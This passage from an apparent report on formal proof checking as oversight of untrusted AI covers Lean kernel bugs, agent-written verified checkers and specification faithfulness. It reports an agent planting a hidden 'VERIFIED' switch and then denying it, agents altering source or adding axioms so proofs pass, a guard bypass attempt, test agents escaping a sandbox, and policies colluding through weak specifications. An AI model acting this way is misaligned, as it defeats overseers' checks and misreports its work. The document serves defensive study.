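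The security advisory *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) does not make this distinction. It describes one flaw, in how the kernel handles projections, and presents nanoda's acceptance of the false proof as evidence that independent rechecking was insufficient to catch it. A reader would conclude that both programs contained the same mistake, and perhaps that a second checker is pointless. The advisory also reports, on 2 August, that no stable release contained the fix, although the release notes for 4.32.2 are dated 28 July. De Moura's account is more reliable on both points because his team had found and repaired the missing check. Brossard separately showed how far the kernel bug reached by proving 0 = 1 in Lean 4.31.0 with every kernel check switched on.

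It is less clear how one proof hit two unrelated bugs in the same week. According to skybrian's extracts, Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that models strong enough to find such bugs had recently become available. If the model did read the report, external checkers are vulnerable each time someone publishes a bug, until users update.

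De Moura expected more of the same. "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels," Brossard's advisory quotes him as commenting.

### More bugs in August and September

The developers then searched the kernel for similar mistakes. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), dated 10 August, lists 12 changes to the kernel and the code around it, including the two July fixes. It labels five of the problems as soundness bugs or issues. Two of those, the Collatz bug and one in how the kernel recognises propositions, could also fool someone who used Comparator without an external checker. Several other changes fix no known bug but make the kernel check more of its own assumptions.

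In September the security company Trail of Bits reported a failure in a different layer, a low-level Lean function that extracts part of a text string. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) shows a nonsensical proof next to Lean's blue check marks. The company found the flaw while using GPT-5.6 to try out a code review method, and stresses that the kernel's soundness was not at fault. Lean's developers made two repairs to the function, one for a memory error and one for a mismatch between its definition in Lean's logic and the compiled code that runs in its place.

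The same kind of mismatch can arise whenever a Lean proof runs compiled code and takes the answer as given, which is much faster than having the kernel work it out. If the compiled code and the logical definition disagree, a false statement can pass. Proofs that use compiled code this way carry a special axiom that appears when users list the axioms. Neither lean4checker nor Comparator can check these proofs, because they have no access to the compiler. Yang and colleagues found that 11 of 197 proofs by another model, Kimina-Prover, relied on compiled code. Overseers can refuse such proofs from an untrusted model, but they would also reject some correct ones.

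Five days after Trail of Bits' report, Lean 4.34.0 closed three more routes to a proof of False. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported all three, using the company's internal models. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes them:

- The kernel remembered which expressions it had found equal and drew further conclusions from that record, so its answer to one question could depend on which questions came before. An OpenAI agent built two different exploits from this.
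- When the kernel could not determine whether something was a proposition, it answered "no" instead of rejecting the proof, and so skipped a safeguard.
- A counter that tracks how many parts of a program are using an object could overflow. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, a prover could use this to corrupt the kernel's data.

The first two are kernel bugs, while the third is in the runtime system beneath the kernel. All three need a deliberately constructed input, so they are unlikely to affect a mathematician who checks only their own work. Lean's trusted computing base also included GMP, a widely used external library for arithmetic on large numbers. The same release does not build with old versions of GMP, because bugs in those versions could lead Lean to unsound results in rare cases.

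### What a second checker adds

A second checker helps as much as Dalrymple and colleagues' calculation suggests when the checkers' faults are random and independent. If each checker accepts one in 1,000 flawed proofs, both will accept only one in a million.

If a prover needs 1,000 hours of search to find an exploitable flaw in either checker, it needs about 2,000 hours to find one in each, plus the time to build a single proof that uses both. The second checker therefore only adds to the prover's effort, even though the probabilities of fooling each checker would multiply if the prover submitted proofs at random.

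The last step may still be difficult or impossible. A proof that exploits the first checker has to get past the second at the same place, or hide something there that the second also overlooks. Both flaws must also be unpatched at the same time, which is why de Moura advises users in the postmortem to keep both programs up to date. The record since July, which includes lean4lean, an external checker written in Lean, shows how much depends on which two programs are used.

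| Flaw in the official checker | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked parameters (Collatz) | Current version rejects the proof, week-old version accepts it | Has the same flaw |
| Answers that depend on earlier questions | Rejects both exploits | Rejects a test proof based on this flaw |
| Missing check on propositions | Accepts the false proof | Believed not to have the flaw |
| Counter overflow in the runtime | Unaffected | Possibly affected, since it runs on Lean's runtime |

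lean4lean shared the Collatz bug because its treatment of inductive types is a port of the official kernel's code. Porting code into another language produces a second program but copies any mistake in the reasoning. An overseer who had chosen lean4lean as the independent check would have gained nothing against this proof.

Programs can share mistakes even if nobody copies any code. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in 1986, when engineers hoped to make critical software reliable by having several teams write the same program and using the majority result. Students at two American universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program from a single specification for a missile-defence problem. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and most of the others failed on fewer than one input in a thousand. But on 1,255 inputs at least two versions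 failed, far more often than would be expected if they failed independently. On two of those inputs, eight versions failed.

This is probably because some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, so people who have never met can overlook the same rare special case in the specification. This may also explain why nanoda and the official kernel both lacked the check on propositions, although nanoda's author may have followed the official kernel's behaviour. Either way, multiplying probabilities to get one in a million was too optimistic even for random faults. A second checker can still help, because on nearly all inputs where one of Knight and Leveson's programs failed, most of the others were right.

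### Repairing a checker

Kumar's proof gives the same result on any machine with the same versions of Lean and nanoda. Gopinathan could therefore take the published files, cut them down to the essential lines, and show the developers which check was missing. They could then add the check and confirm that the kernel rejected the proof. The fix came three days after publication.

Nobody can repair a colluding monitor this way, because there is no missing line of code to find in its weights. If overseers retrained it on the back door it let through, they would know that it now flags that back door, but not whether it still has the aim that led it to pass the code.

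Once a checker is repaired, overseers can also run every stored proof through the new kernel, as Brossard recommends, without reading any of them. Valid proofs normally pass again, and a proof that depended on the bug fails, even if nobody had suspected it. This matters because an untrusted model that has discovered a flaw has no reason to report it. Overseers can't recheck a monitor's old suspicion scores in the same way. They can run a different monitor on the same code, but then they have to decide how far to trust that one.

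Rechecking sometimes comes too late to prevent harm. The flaw in how the kernel remembered equal expressions was present in versions 4.28.0, 4.29.1 and 4.33.0. If a policy had used this flaw to get a back door onto the server, a recheck in September would have revealed the false proof, but the intruder might have copied the records months earlier.

### One small kernel or many competing ones

The bugs of 2026 revived an old disagreement about how to build a kernel. Paulson, who wrote the comparison of the de Bruijn criterion and the LCF architecture, responded to the Collatz case in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog, Machine Logic. He concedes that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too, and that another might turn up tomorrow. But the question in his title is about a difference in design, namely how much goes into the kernel.

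Lean's kernel has built-in rules for inductive types, including nested ones, and the Collatz bug was in the code for those rules. Isabelle's main logic has no such rules in its kernel. A package outside the kernel constructs each new type from simpler notions, and the kernel checks every step. If a step is wrong, the construction fails and the user gets an error message rather than a false theorem. Paulson (2017), in *Computational Logic*, describes it as a strength of the LCF approach that users' code can help construct proofs without compromising correctness.

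Lean's kernel is small compared with the rest of the system, but its developers did not make it as small as possible. Van Doorn (2025) tentatively estimated it at 20,000 lines, four times the figure in the paper on patent analysis, and noted that the boundary between the kernel and the rest of Lean is not sharp. He estimated the external checkers at 6,000 to 8,000 lines. Appel and colleagues used a rate of one security bug per 3,000 lines, taken from early web browsers. At that rate, a 20,000-line kernel would contain about seven bugs and a 7,000-line checker about two.

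A smaller kernel can make checking a large library slow, because each construction moved out of the kernel becomes a longer proof for the kernel to check. Lean also could not easily adopt Isabelle's design, because its whole mathematical library uses a logic that includes inductive types. A smaller kernel also would not have prevented the counter overflow, which was in the runtime system.

De Moura and his colleagues consider having many kernels more important. In a June 2026 presentation, Lean (2026) invited anyone to write one, arguing that a disagreement between two independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. But if both kernels lack the same check, as the official kernel and nanoda did in September, comparing their verdicts does not reveal the omission.

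A proof system can have both a small kernel and several implementations of it, since a small kernel is easier to write several times. A Metamath verifier can fit in 300 lines of Python. Different people have written many of them, and the Metamath community runs several on changes to its main library.

Lean's developers have set up a public competition, the Lean Kernel Arena, that tests whether checkers accept valid proofs and reject false ones. Its *Test "rec-missing-ih"* contains a proof of False based on the bug in how the official kernel remembered equal expressions. Of 18 programs, 12 rejected the proof, one crashed, one declined the test, and four accepted it. Two of those four were the alternative checkers rpylean and nyaya. The others were an old version of the official kernel and a program called parse-only, which apparently just reads the file.

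The arena's false proofs test a proof checker as planted attacks test a monitor, but a good record on them is limited evidence about unknown flaws. The Lean Kernel Arena's *sonanoda* reports that sonanoda, an experimental variant of nanoda, rejected all 49 false proofs and accepted 100 of 102 valid ones. If the 49 were a random sample of the attacks the checker will face, the rule of 3/n would bound its miss rate at about 6%. But they are mostly useful for catching mistakes that someone has already thought of, and a prover will look for new ones.

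Only a proof that the checker is correct can rule out unknown flaws. Such proofs exist for systems other than Lean. Candle is a version of the proof assistant HOL Light whose soundness proof covers its machine code. The MetaRocq project has verified a checker for most of Rocq's core logic, assuming the logic itself is consistent. Kang and Kim found no such proof for Lean's current official kernel. Mario Carneiro wrote lean4lean partly so that Lean's users could prove it correct, but the bug it inherited from the official kernel shows that no finished proof covered its handling of inductive types.

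A soundness proof for the kernel's source code would have exposed the Collatz bug and both kernel bugs that Selsam reported. It would have missed the counter overflow unless it also covered the runtime system, as Candle's proof does.

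## Systems that accept AI work only with a checked proof

Lean's kernel checks a proof that spells out every step. Many tools for verifying ordinary programs never produce such a proof. Verus, a verifier for programs written in Rust, translates a program and its specification into formulas and sends them to the solver z3. If z3 returns "unsatisfiable" for every formula, Verus accepts the program. Users therefore have to trust both z3 and the code that does the translation, which are large and change often. Researchers have found dozens of soundness bugs in z3 alone.

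The system Philipp presented in November 2026 accepts an answer from z3 only if a verified checker approves a certificate for it. AI agents wrote all the code and proofs, including those of the checkers, so the system also tests whether people can rely on a checker an untrusted AI wrote.

### Code that no person reviewed

Philipp decided what to build and reviewed the specifications. The agents, most of them running Claude Opus 5.5, wrote 44,653 lines of Isabelle and 87,245 lines of Rust. The specifications come to 2,546 lines in Isabelle and 2,538 in Verus, about 4% of that total, and no person reviewed the rest.

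The easiest way for an agent to cheat would be to weaken a specification until any program satisfied it. Philipp therefore *freezes* each specification after review, and a guard program then blocks agents from changing the file. An agent that finds a specification unworkable can only report the problem, with evidence. Any mistake that the review missed stays in the frozen specification.

Most certificate formats have two checkers. To build the first, agents define the format in Isabelle, prove that an accepted certificate implies the claim, and have Isabelle generate the checker from the definitions. Other agents then write a faster checker in Rust and verify it with Verus, using a specification that copies the Isabelle definitions line by line. When both checkers run, a false certificate gets through only if both wrongly accept it. Queries about bit-vectors and floating-point numbers, the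 forms in which processors store numbers, have only an Isabelle checker.

Verus relies on z3 to verify the Rust checkers, which looks circular. To address this, the agents extended z3 to write a certificate with each "unsatisfiable" answer. An Isabelle checker, which does not depend on Verus, accepted every certificate that z3 wrote while verifying the Rust checkers.

The system certified all 3,726 queries from 20 Rust packages, 3,710 of them with both checkers and 16 with the bit-vector checker alone. This took 1,345 seconds, about as long as Verus took to verify the packages. But 3,533 of the queries came from the three Rust checkers themselves. The other 17 packages are examples, nine from an earlier tutorial by Philipp and eight that an agent wrote to explore Verus's features, so the result is weak evidence about programs that other people have written.

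A larger test used answer-set programming, in which a user writes rules and a solver looks for sets of facts that fit them. Security analysts can use it to check whether any attack on a protocol exists. The solver clingo completed 15,693 runs in which it could write a proof, and both checkers accepted 15,662 of them. The other 31 runs produced no valid proof, so their answers remain uncertified. The agents had already tested the system on the same families of problems while building it.

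Philipp's *trust manifest* lists everything that remains in the trusted computing base, including Isabelle's kernel, the compilers, the part of Verus that reads Rust, the programs that read input files, and the functions that print verdicts. z3 must still be trusted for 87 proof obligations in Verus's standard library.

No person read the programs that read input files, either. In a review, 18 errors were deliberately added to the program that reads bit-vector queries, and the agents' original tests missed 15 of them. One of the errors made the program confuse "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". The agents' new tests catch all 18.

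### Faults in other solvers and checkers

Comparing existing tools with the verified checkers and other references exposed defects in three proof checkers and five solvers. One of the proof checkers, drat-trim, treats a number with a leading zero as octal. Philipp gave it a formula requiring variable 8 to be true and variable 10 to be false, with the second condition written as "-010". In octal, 010 means 8, so drat-trim read the formula as requiring variable 8 to be both true and false, and accepted a one-line proof of the contradiction.

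A second checker, lrat-check, accepts the empty clause even when the hint for that clause leads to no contradiction. It would have accepted the last step of the two-variable refutation after clause 4 was deleted. The third, lrat-trim, mishandles clauses that are always true.

Four of the solvers, including z3 and clasp (the solver inside clingo), answered "unsatisfiable" to problems that have solutions. The fifth, Sundance, ignores commands that withdraw an assumption. In Philipp's example, a script assumes x = 1, withdraws that assumption, and then assumes x = 2. Sundance keeps both assumptions, reports a contradiction and supplies a proof. Philipp's verified checker accepts the proof because it is valid for the problem with both assumptions. To prevent this, a checker has to read the original problem instead of relying on the solver's version.

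### Reviews and planted defects

Philipp's system also checks the last step of Verus's translation, from an intermediate language to the queries. For this, the agents had to define in Isabelle what programs in the intermediate language mean. The definition went through six reviews before Philipp froze it, and four of the reviews turned up faults. The agents' validation program had reported full success every time. In the fourth review, the reviewer constructed a name that two parts of the system interpreted differently, and this made the system report a false proof as both validated and certified.

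The reviewers were AI agents working separately from the agents that wrote the definition. Anyone can run a working counterexample, so nobody has to trust the reviewer that produced it. But a report of no faults has to be taken on trust, like a low suspicion score from a monitor. Philipp notes that all the agents belong to one model family and that working separately does not make their mistakes independent. The two reviews that passed could therefore have missed the same fault.

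Philipp then tested the system with planted defects. The table shows how many passed the automatic checks before and after repairs.

| Planted defect | Number | Passed before | Passed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| False SAT certificate | 5 | 0 | no repair needed |
| Faulty translation into queries | 39 | 0 | no repair needed |
| Change to a frozen specification | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Hidden gap in a proof | 4 | 2 | 0 |
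| Test that cannot fail | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| False verdict in the output code | 3 | 3 | 0 |

No false certificate got through, but the tools guarding the process let 14 of 17 defects pass. The guard on frozen specifications blocked changes made with file-editing tools, but agents could change the same files with shell commands. The program that looked for gaps in proofs read one line at a time, so it missed a command that continued on the next line.

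Philipp had first tried to have AI agents attack the system on their own, telling them to deceive the checks. The models' safety training mostly stopped them, but one agent had already changed the functions that print the verdict so that, if someone set a certain environment variable, the checker would print "VERIFIED" for a proof it had rejected. The agent's final report claimed that it had created nothing. Because the agent was following instructions, this is not evidence of spontaneous deception, but it shows why overseers should inspect the files instead of relying on an agent's report.

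After repairs, the checks caught every planted defect. But Philipp retested the repairs only on the attacks they were written for, and an AI agent had written the list of attacks. Two of the three output defects had already got past a first repair. The guards also run under the agents' own user account, so an agent could look for a way to disable them. Once, a guard blocked the coordinating agent from deleting a leftover copy of the code, which it was only trying to tidy up. The agent then tried a lower-level command that the guard did not cover, and a separate permission system stopped it.

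All these results come from one author who tested the system on one laptop. Others can rerun the checks on the finished code and proofs, but they cannot reproduce the process that created them.

### Thompson's compiler

In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described an attack that source-code review cannot detect. It starts with a change to a compiler. Whenever the compiler compiles the Unix login program, it adds a secret password that opens every account. The login program's source code looks normal, but at this stage anyone who reads the compiler's source can see the change.

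Developers build a new version of a compiler by running its source through an existing compiler. Thompson therefore added a second change, which makes the altered compiler insert both changes whenever it compiles a compiler. The attacker can compile this version once and then delete both changes from the source. Every compiler later built with the resulting compiler contains the attack, although neither the compiler's source nor the login program's source shows any sign of it.

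If an untrusted AI writes a proof checker, a soundness theorem rules out any back door that makes the checker accept false proofs. In Philipp's test, the checker rejected all five false certificates, as the theorem guarantees. The theorem does not stop the checker from rejecting valid proofs, and only the 14 worked examples and the performance tests could reveal that error.

The theorem also covers only the source code, so Thompson's attack remains possible. Philipp's agents did not write the compilers, and the two checkers use different ones, so a single corrupted compiler would affect only one of them. But Philipp leaves attacks on the build machine out of the threat model. A second agent rebuilds each program and compares the result with the first build, which catches a substituted program but not a corrupted compiler that both agents use.

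A proof that covers the checker's machine code would remove the need to trust its compiler. The checker cake_lpr, which Philipp used for comparison, has such a proof but is about eight times slower than Philipp's Rust checker. However, the program that checked cake_lpr's proof also came from a compiler, which people must then trust instead. Proving a checker correct therefore addresses the worry about what the AI wrote, but people must still trust some older software that the AI did not write. This helps only as long as the AI has had no chance to alter that software.

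### A checker inside the Linux kernel

The Linux kernel (the core of the operating system, unrelated to a proof assistant's kernel) lets users load small programs called BPF programs, for example to process network traffic. Because these programs run inside the kernel, it first checks that they use memory safely and eventually finish. The check is cautious and rejects many safe programs. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that writes two records into an 800-byte buffer. The first record takes n bytes and the second takes at most the remaining 800 − n, so the second always fits. But the kernel tracks the range of each number separately. It calculates that the second record starts somewhere between 0 and 800 and may be up to 800 bytes long, and therefore that the record could end at byte 1,600.

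Two recent projects address this with a form of proof-carrying code. When the kernel cannot establish that a step is safe, the user can supply a proof that it is. In this example, the proof has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. The kernel needs a proof checker to check it. In one of the projects, BCF, the checker is about 5,000 lines of C and has not been verified.

Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in BCF's checker. At the rate of security bugs that Appel and colleagues took from early web browsers, a program of this length would contain about two. One of the 13 is a rule for comparing products that ignores overflow. The rule treats "64 × 2 is less than 0 × 2" as equivalent to "64 is less than 0", because multiplying both sides by 2 should not change their order. But signed 8-bit numbers run from −128 to 127, so 64 × 2 wraps around to −128, which makes the first statement true and the second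 false. The researchers used this contradiction to build a 13-step certificate that the checker accepts for any safety condition, so an attacker could use it to load an unsafe program.

The replacement, Keel, comes with Lean proofs that it accepts a certificate only if the unsafe case is impossible, and that its C code never misuses memory. Its running time and memory use grow at most in proportion to the input, so an attacker can't stall the kernel with a long certificate. The failed proof for that rule revealed the overflow bug.

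Claude Code and Google's Gemini 4 Argon helped write the checker and its proofs, but Cai and colleagues rely on Lean rather than the AI tools to ensure that the proofs are correct. They still have to trust the part of Linux that writes the safety condition, their definitions of C and of the kernel's functions, the program that prints the C code, and the C compiler.

The two proofs about the C code take up 65,261 lines. The verified checker is 1.3 times as fast as BCF's and gave the same verdict on all 1,588 program files from real projects. Keel is a research prototype, which the researchers ran in virtual machines with a modified pre-release version of Linux 6.19.

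### An operating system verified down to its machine code

Keel's proofs stop at the C code. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) verifies the compiled program itself. The program is xv6, a small Unix-like operating system whose 6,657 lines of C and assembly code compile to 8,725 machine instructions. The theorem covers the exact bytes the compiler produces, running on a detailed model of a computer with RISC-V processors. If the compiler had added a secret password, the proof would have to account for those instructions too. The proof also covers harmless changes the compiler made, such as replacing a division by 360 with a shift and a multiplication by a huge constant, and shows that the result is the same.

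The theorem implies that if a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. This holds however eight processor cores interleave their work, and after power failures. A system that printed nothing would also satisfy the theorem, so the researchers ran xv6 to confirm that it responds. The theorem also does not rule out one program spying on another.

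The proof is about 1.6 million lines of Rocq, or roughly 240 for each line of xv6. Kaashoek and Zeldovich finished it in 102 days with many copies of Claude Code working in parallel. They did not have to read the proofs, because Rocq checks them, but they had to design most of the abstractions themselves. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. When they gave an agent a goal they did not fully understand, it often produced more and more lemmas without getting closer to a proof.

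The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6. One of them made a statement about the file system impossible to prove, and the agents did not recognise why. On one attempt, an agent changed xv6's source code so that the proof would go through, and on another, an agent added an axiom. Kaashoek and Zeldovich caught both without having to decide whether the agent had meant to cheat, because agents could not alter the official copy of xv6 and an automatic report lists every axiom that the main theorem uses.

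Both safeguards missed a third problem. Near the end of the project, the researchers asked an agent whether the work was complete. It replied that the theorem about recovery after a crash was empty, because it assumed that the computer started with a fresh disk each time. An agent had recorded this in a long project document that the researchers had not read in full.

The trusted base consists of Rocq, the model of the computer and the statement of the theorem. The researchers based the model on the official description of RISC-V processors, then compared it with an emulator, a physical circuit board and a simulated processor, and found a bug in the description. Rocq is itself compiled, so Thompson's argument still applies to it. But a corrupted compiler would have to make Rocq accept a false proof about xv6, which is much harder than adding a password to a login program. Kaashoek and Zeldovich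 have also ported the whole proof to Lean, so an attacker would have to corrupt both systems.

### A proved boundary around an untrusted model

The xv6 proof also covers programs that nobody has verified. It assumes such a program may execute any instructions, and shows that the operating system remains intact. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, treat an AI model the same way. They verify the agent framework, the software that carries out the actions a model requests, and make no assumptions about the model. In the proof, the model is a function that may return any action from a fixed list. The framework must obey its rules whatever the model returns, so the guarantee still holds if the model becomes more capable or has harmful aims.

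Their example is PocketFlow, a very small framework with four kinds of action. They proved that it reads files only inside a chosen folder, calls only tools on an approved list and stops after a set number of steps. An automated pipeline of Claude models wrote the specification and the proof in Dafny, a program verifier that also translates the verified code into Python. Each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens, and Dafny needed at most 2.5 seconds to check each path through the program. This is far less computation than the xv6 proof needed, largely because the framework is small and its rules are simple.

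The guarantee assumes that the agent can affect the world only through the framework. If the approved tools include one that runs arbitrary commands, the proof offers little protection, and Moon and Varshney recommend adding a sandbox that restricts the whole program. Users also have to trust Dafny, its compiler and the rules themselves. Philipp points out that such systems also depend on the solver behind the verifier.

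Such a boundary could prevent the policy from contacting the server while it writes the server's access-control function. It would not prevent the policy from writing the header flaw, because the task requires allowing the policy to write the function. Overseers would still need a monitor or a proof to check the function.

The pipeline normally hides the program's source from the AI model that writes the safety property, so that the specification doesn't merely restate what the program already does. It also runs three tests on each specification, two of which deliberately damage the proof to check that Dafny rejects it. For comparison, Moon and Varshney ran the pipeline with the source visible on an agent that searches documents. The standard template had no field for the action that mattered in this agent. The AI model identified the mismatch and left the nearest field, a list, empty. A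 rule about every entry in a list holds automatically if the list is empty, so the specification passed all three tests and Dafny accepted the proof, even though the rule no longer restricted anything the agent did.

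## Who checks the specification

Suppose a developer wants a program f that sorts lists of numbers, and writes this specification:

∀l: ordered(f(l))

The specification requires f to return a list in ascending order for every list l. An AI model delivers a program that always returns the empty list, along with a proof that the program meets the specification. The proof is valid because an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order.

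A proof checker cannot detect that a specification differs from what the developer intended, because the developer's intention is not one of its inputs. If the program meets the specification, the checker should accept the proof, and a second checker or a fully verified one would accept it too.

The specification also has to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input. *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026) requires the output to be sorted and a permutation of the input. For lists without repeated numbers, the paper treats two lists as permutations of each other if every number in one also occurs in the other. Using that test for lists with repeats would be a mistake, because it accepts [1, 3] as the sorted version of [3, 1, 3].

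A weak theorem statement is sometimes deliberate. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) includes a proved theorem about a sorting function in which the condition on the output is "True". The theorem establishes that the function returns a result without an error for inputs up to a certain length, but nothing about what the result is. This guarantee is useful, but a reader who sees only that the function has a proved theorem may assume that it sorts correctly.

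### What a safety proof depends on

Kang and Kim give four conditions that must hold before an accepted safety proof makes a deployed system safe. The verifier must be sound, and the logic must be consistent. The definitions must be adequate, so that the formal statement matches what people mean by safety. The model in the proof must also match the deployed system.

They write the safety of a program P as

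∀x ∀s: ¬Viol(P, x, s)

where Viol(P, x, s) means that P, run on input x for s steps, has done something forbidden. The third condition concerns the definition of Viol, and the sorting specification fails it. The fourth concerns the link between these symbols and real machines, such as which of the system's connections count as inputs. Many proofs can share a verifier, a logic and a library of definitions, but the match between model and system is a new question for each deployment.

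Kang and Kim illustrate the fourth condition with an incident from July 2026. AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped from an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face. They got out through the package registry, the one component with limited internet access. OpenAI had tested the environment, but the tests treated the registry only as a channel for fetching software packages. The agents could also make it send other requests. Nobody had proved the environment safe, but even a valid proof that made the same assumption about the registry would not have prevented the escape.

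Ten AI agents wrote the compression program lean-zip and proved it correct in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then unpacking any data smaller than one gigabyte returns the original. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip. A Claude agent that did not know the code had been verified attacked it with fuzzers, which are programs that feed in huge numbers of malformed files and check for crashes. In about 19 hours, the fuzzers ran lean-zip nearly 106 million times and found no memory faults in the verified code.

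They found two faults outside the scope of the proofs. One was in the unverified code that reads ZIP archive headers. If the header of a 156-byte file gives the size of its contents as several exabytes, lean-zip tries to reserve that much memory and crashes.

The other was in Lean's runtime system and affected every version of Lean up to April 2026. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes. If a file gives n as 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum is too large for a 64-bit number and wraps around to 23. The runtime then reads the file's data into a space of only 23 bytes, overwriting the memory beyond it. The proofs assumed that the runtime reserves as much memory as the program requests.

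The round-trip theorem also covers only files that lean-zip itself compressed, whereas an attacker can send any file. It would hold even for a pair of functions that copied their input unchanged. lean-zip has further proofs about the compression format, so its correctness does not rest on this theorem alone.

### How often formal statements are wrong

Mistakes in a specification are easiest to count in mathematics, where there is usually an informal original to compare against. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) examines five sets of Lean problems that researchers use to measure how well AI systems prove theorems. Across 13 versions of these sets, automatic checkers raised 4,833 warnings, 398 of them with a machine-checkable certificate of a defect. The versions overlap, so these totals are not error rates. In the largest set, FormalMath, the checkers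 certified 141 defects among 5,560 problems, or about one for every 40. This count leaves out mistakes that a program can't certify, such as a formal statement that is true but easier than the original.

Many of the warnings concern Lean's conventions for arithmetic. Lean gives every operation a result for every input, so 2/0 is 0, and for natural numbers 2 − 3 is also 0. A formula copied from a textbook can therefore change meaning without producing an error. In other cases the assumptions contradict each other. One problem required that no number smaller than N be a period of a sequence, but its definition counted zero as a period of every sequence. No sequence could meet the requirement, so a prover could derive any conclusion from it.

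Defects in a formal statement can make a prover look worse or better than it is. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave two AI provers 20 problems with certified defects, and neither solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. A defect made a prover look better when the AI system Aristotle solved a formal version of Erdős Problem 124 that was weaker than Erdős intended. Nobody noticed the difference until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

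*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) reports that the FormalConjectures collection held 3,604 statements in October 2026, and that its maintainers had accepted 511 corrections to statements that did not match the original. That is about one correction for every seven statements, though some statements may have needed more than one.

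### When an AI writes the statement

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had AI systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. Lean can confirm that a translation is well formed, but not that it means the same as the original. An agent built on GPT-5.2 produced well-formed translations of 87.2% of the statements, and two AI judges accepted the translations of 57.7% of all 227 as faithful. Human reviewers then examined the 67 well-formed translations that the judges had rejected, and a majority found 54 of them unfaithful. Lean therefore accepted wrong translations of at least 24% of the 227 statements.

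According to one textbook statement, a nonempty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The unstated assumption is that every matrix in the set has an inverse. Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition in the Lean translation but does not contain the identity, so the translated statement is false.

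Lean's error messages helped the agent much more with form than with meaning. They raised the share of well-formed translations by 49 percentage points on average, but translations that the judges rejected accounted for 22 of those points. An agent can lose part of a statement's meaning while repairing it to satisfy Lean.

Newer models do much better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced well-formed translations of 94% and 96% of the statements without any tools, and GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted 83% for each. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then reviewed the 54 rejected translations and classified only four as real errors. They attributed the other rejections mainly to the judge, which had given essentially identical translations grades of 10 and 2. Nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, so the newer models' overall error rate is unknown.

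In software, whoever writes the specification can usually see the program as well as the description of what it should do. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested whether seeing the program makes models write unfaithful specifications. They gave three models the text of a programming-contest problem and a human-written C program for it, without revealing whether the program was correct, and asked for a formal specification. Of the 1,403 programs, 903 were wrong and should therefore fail verification against a faithful specification.

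Each model wrote a faithful specification, as judged by the researchers' tests, for only about a quarter of the wrong programs. Most of the other specifications let no wrong program pass, because they were malformed or verification failed for some other reason. But of the 727 wrong programs for which GPT-5.5 wrote a well-formed specification, 33 passed. In 27 of those cases the specification copied the program's error, and in the other six it was too weak to expose the error. With the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, 83 of 490 passed. The researchers had switched off the models' extended reasoning, which may have made the results worse.

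Hiding the program from the specification's writer, as Moon and Varshney's pipeline does, prevents this copying but makes verification harder, because the verifier needs details that depend on the code, such as facts that stay true each time a loop repeats. On the 500 correct programs, verification succeeded for 18% of the specifications when the models were given the description and the program, but for only 9% when they were given the description and the function's signature. Wang and colleagues also had the model work out the requirements from the description before looking at the program. On the wrong programs, this alone raised the number of faithful specifications only from 676 to 680, out of 2,709 attempts.

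### The reviewer is a monitor again

If the policy writes the specification, somebody has to judge whether it matches what the users want. Overseers who lack the time may ask another AI model to do this. That model is then a monitor, and if it is a copy of the policy, the overseers are again relying on untrusted monitoring.

A policy trying to get into the server can write a specification that counts the header as an administrator's login, then prove that its flawed access-control function meets that specification. This requires no bug in Lean's kernel. The reviewing model uses judgment, which the kernel does not, so it may pass this definition by mistake, through collusion, or because a comment misled it. The proof can then do harm if people take it as a reason not to read the code.

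Adding a second AI reviewer may change little. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.2 accepted 1,326 translations as faithful, and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 1,309 of those. Zhang and colleagues do not treat the agreement as independent confirmation, since different models tend to make the same mistakes.

Even an honest reviewer's warnings become less reliable as bad specifications become rarer. Suppose the reviewer flags 10% of faithful specifications and misses 10% of bad ones. If 300 of 1,000 specifications are bad, it flags 270 bad ones and 70 faithful ones, so 79% of its warnings are correct. If only 10 are bad, it flags 9 bad ones and 99 faithful ones, so 8% are correct. Overseers who investigate a hundred warnings and find eight or nine real faults may stop investigating, which would benefit a policy that weakens specifications only occasionally.

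Overseers have less to read when they review specifications instead of code. In Philipp's system, the specifications were about 4% of what the agents wrote. Overseers can therefore use methods that would take too long for the code itself.

### Human review

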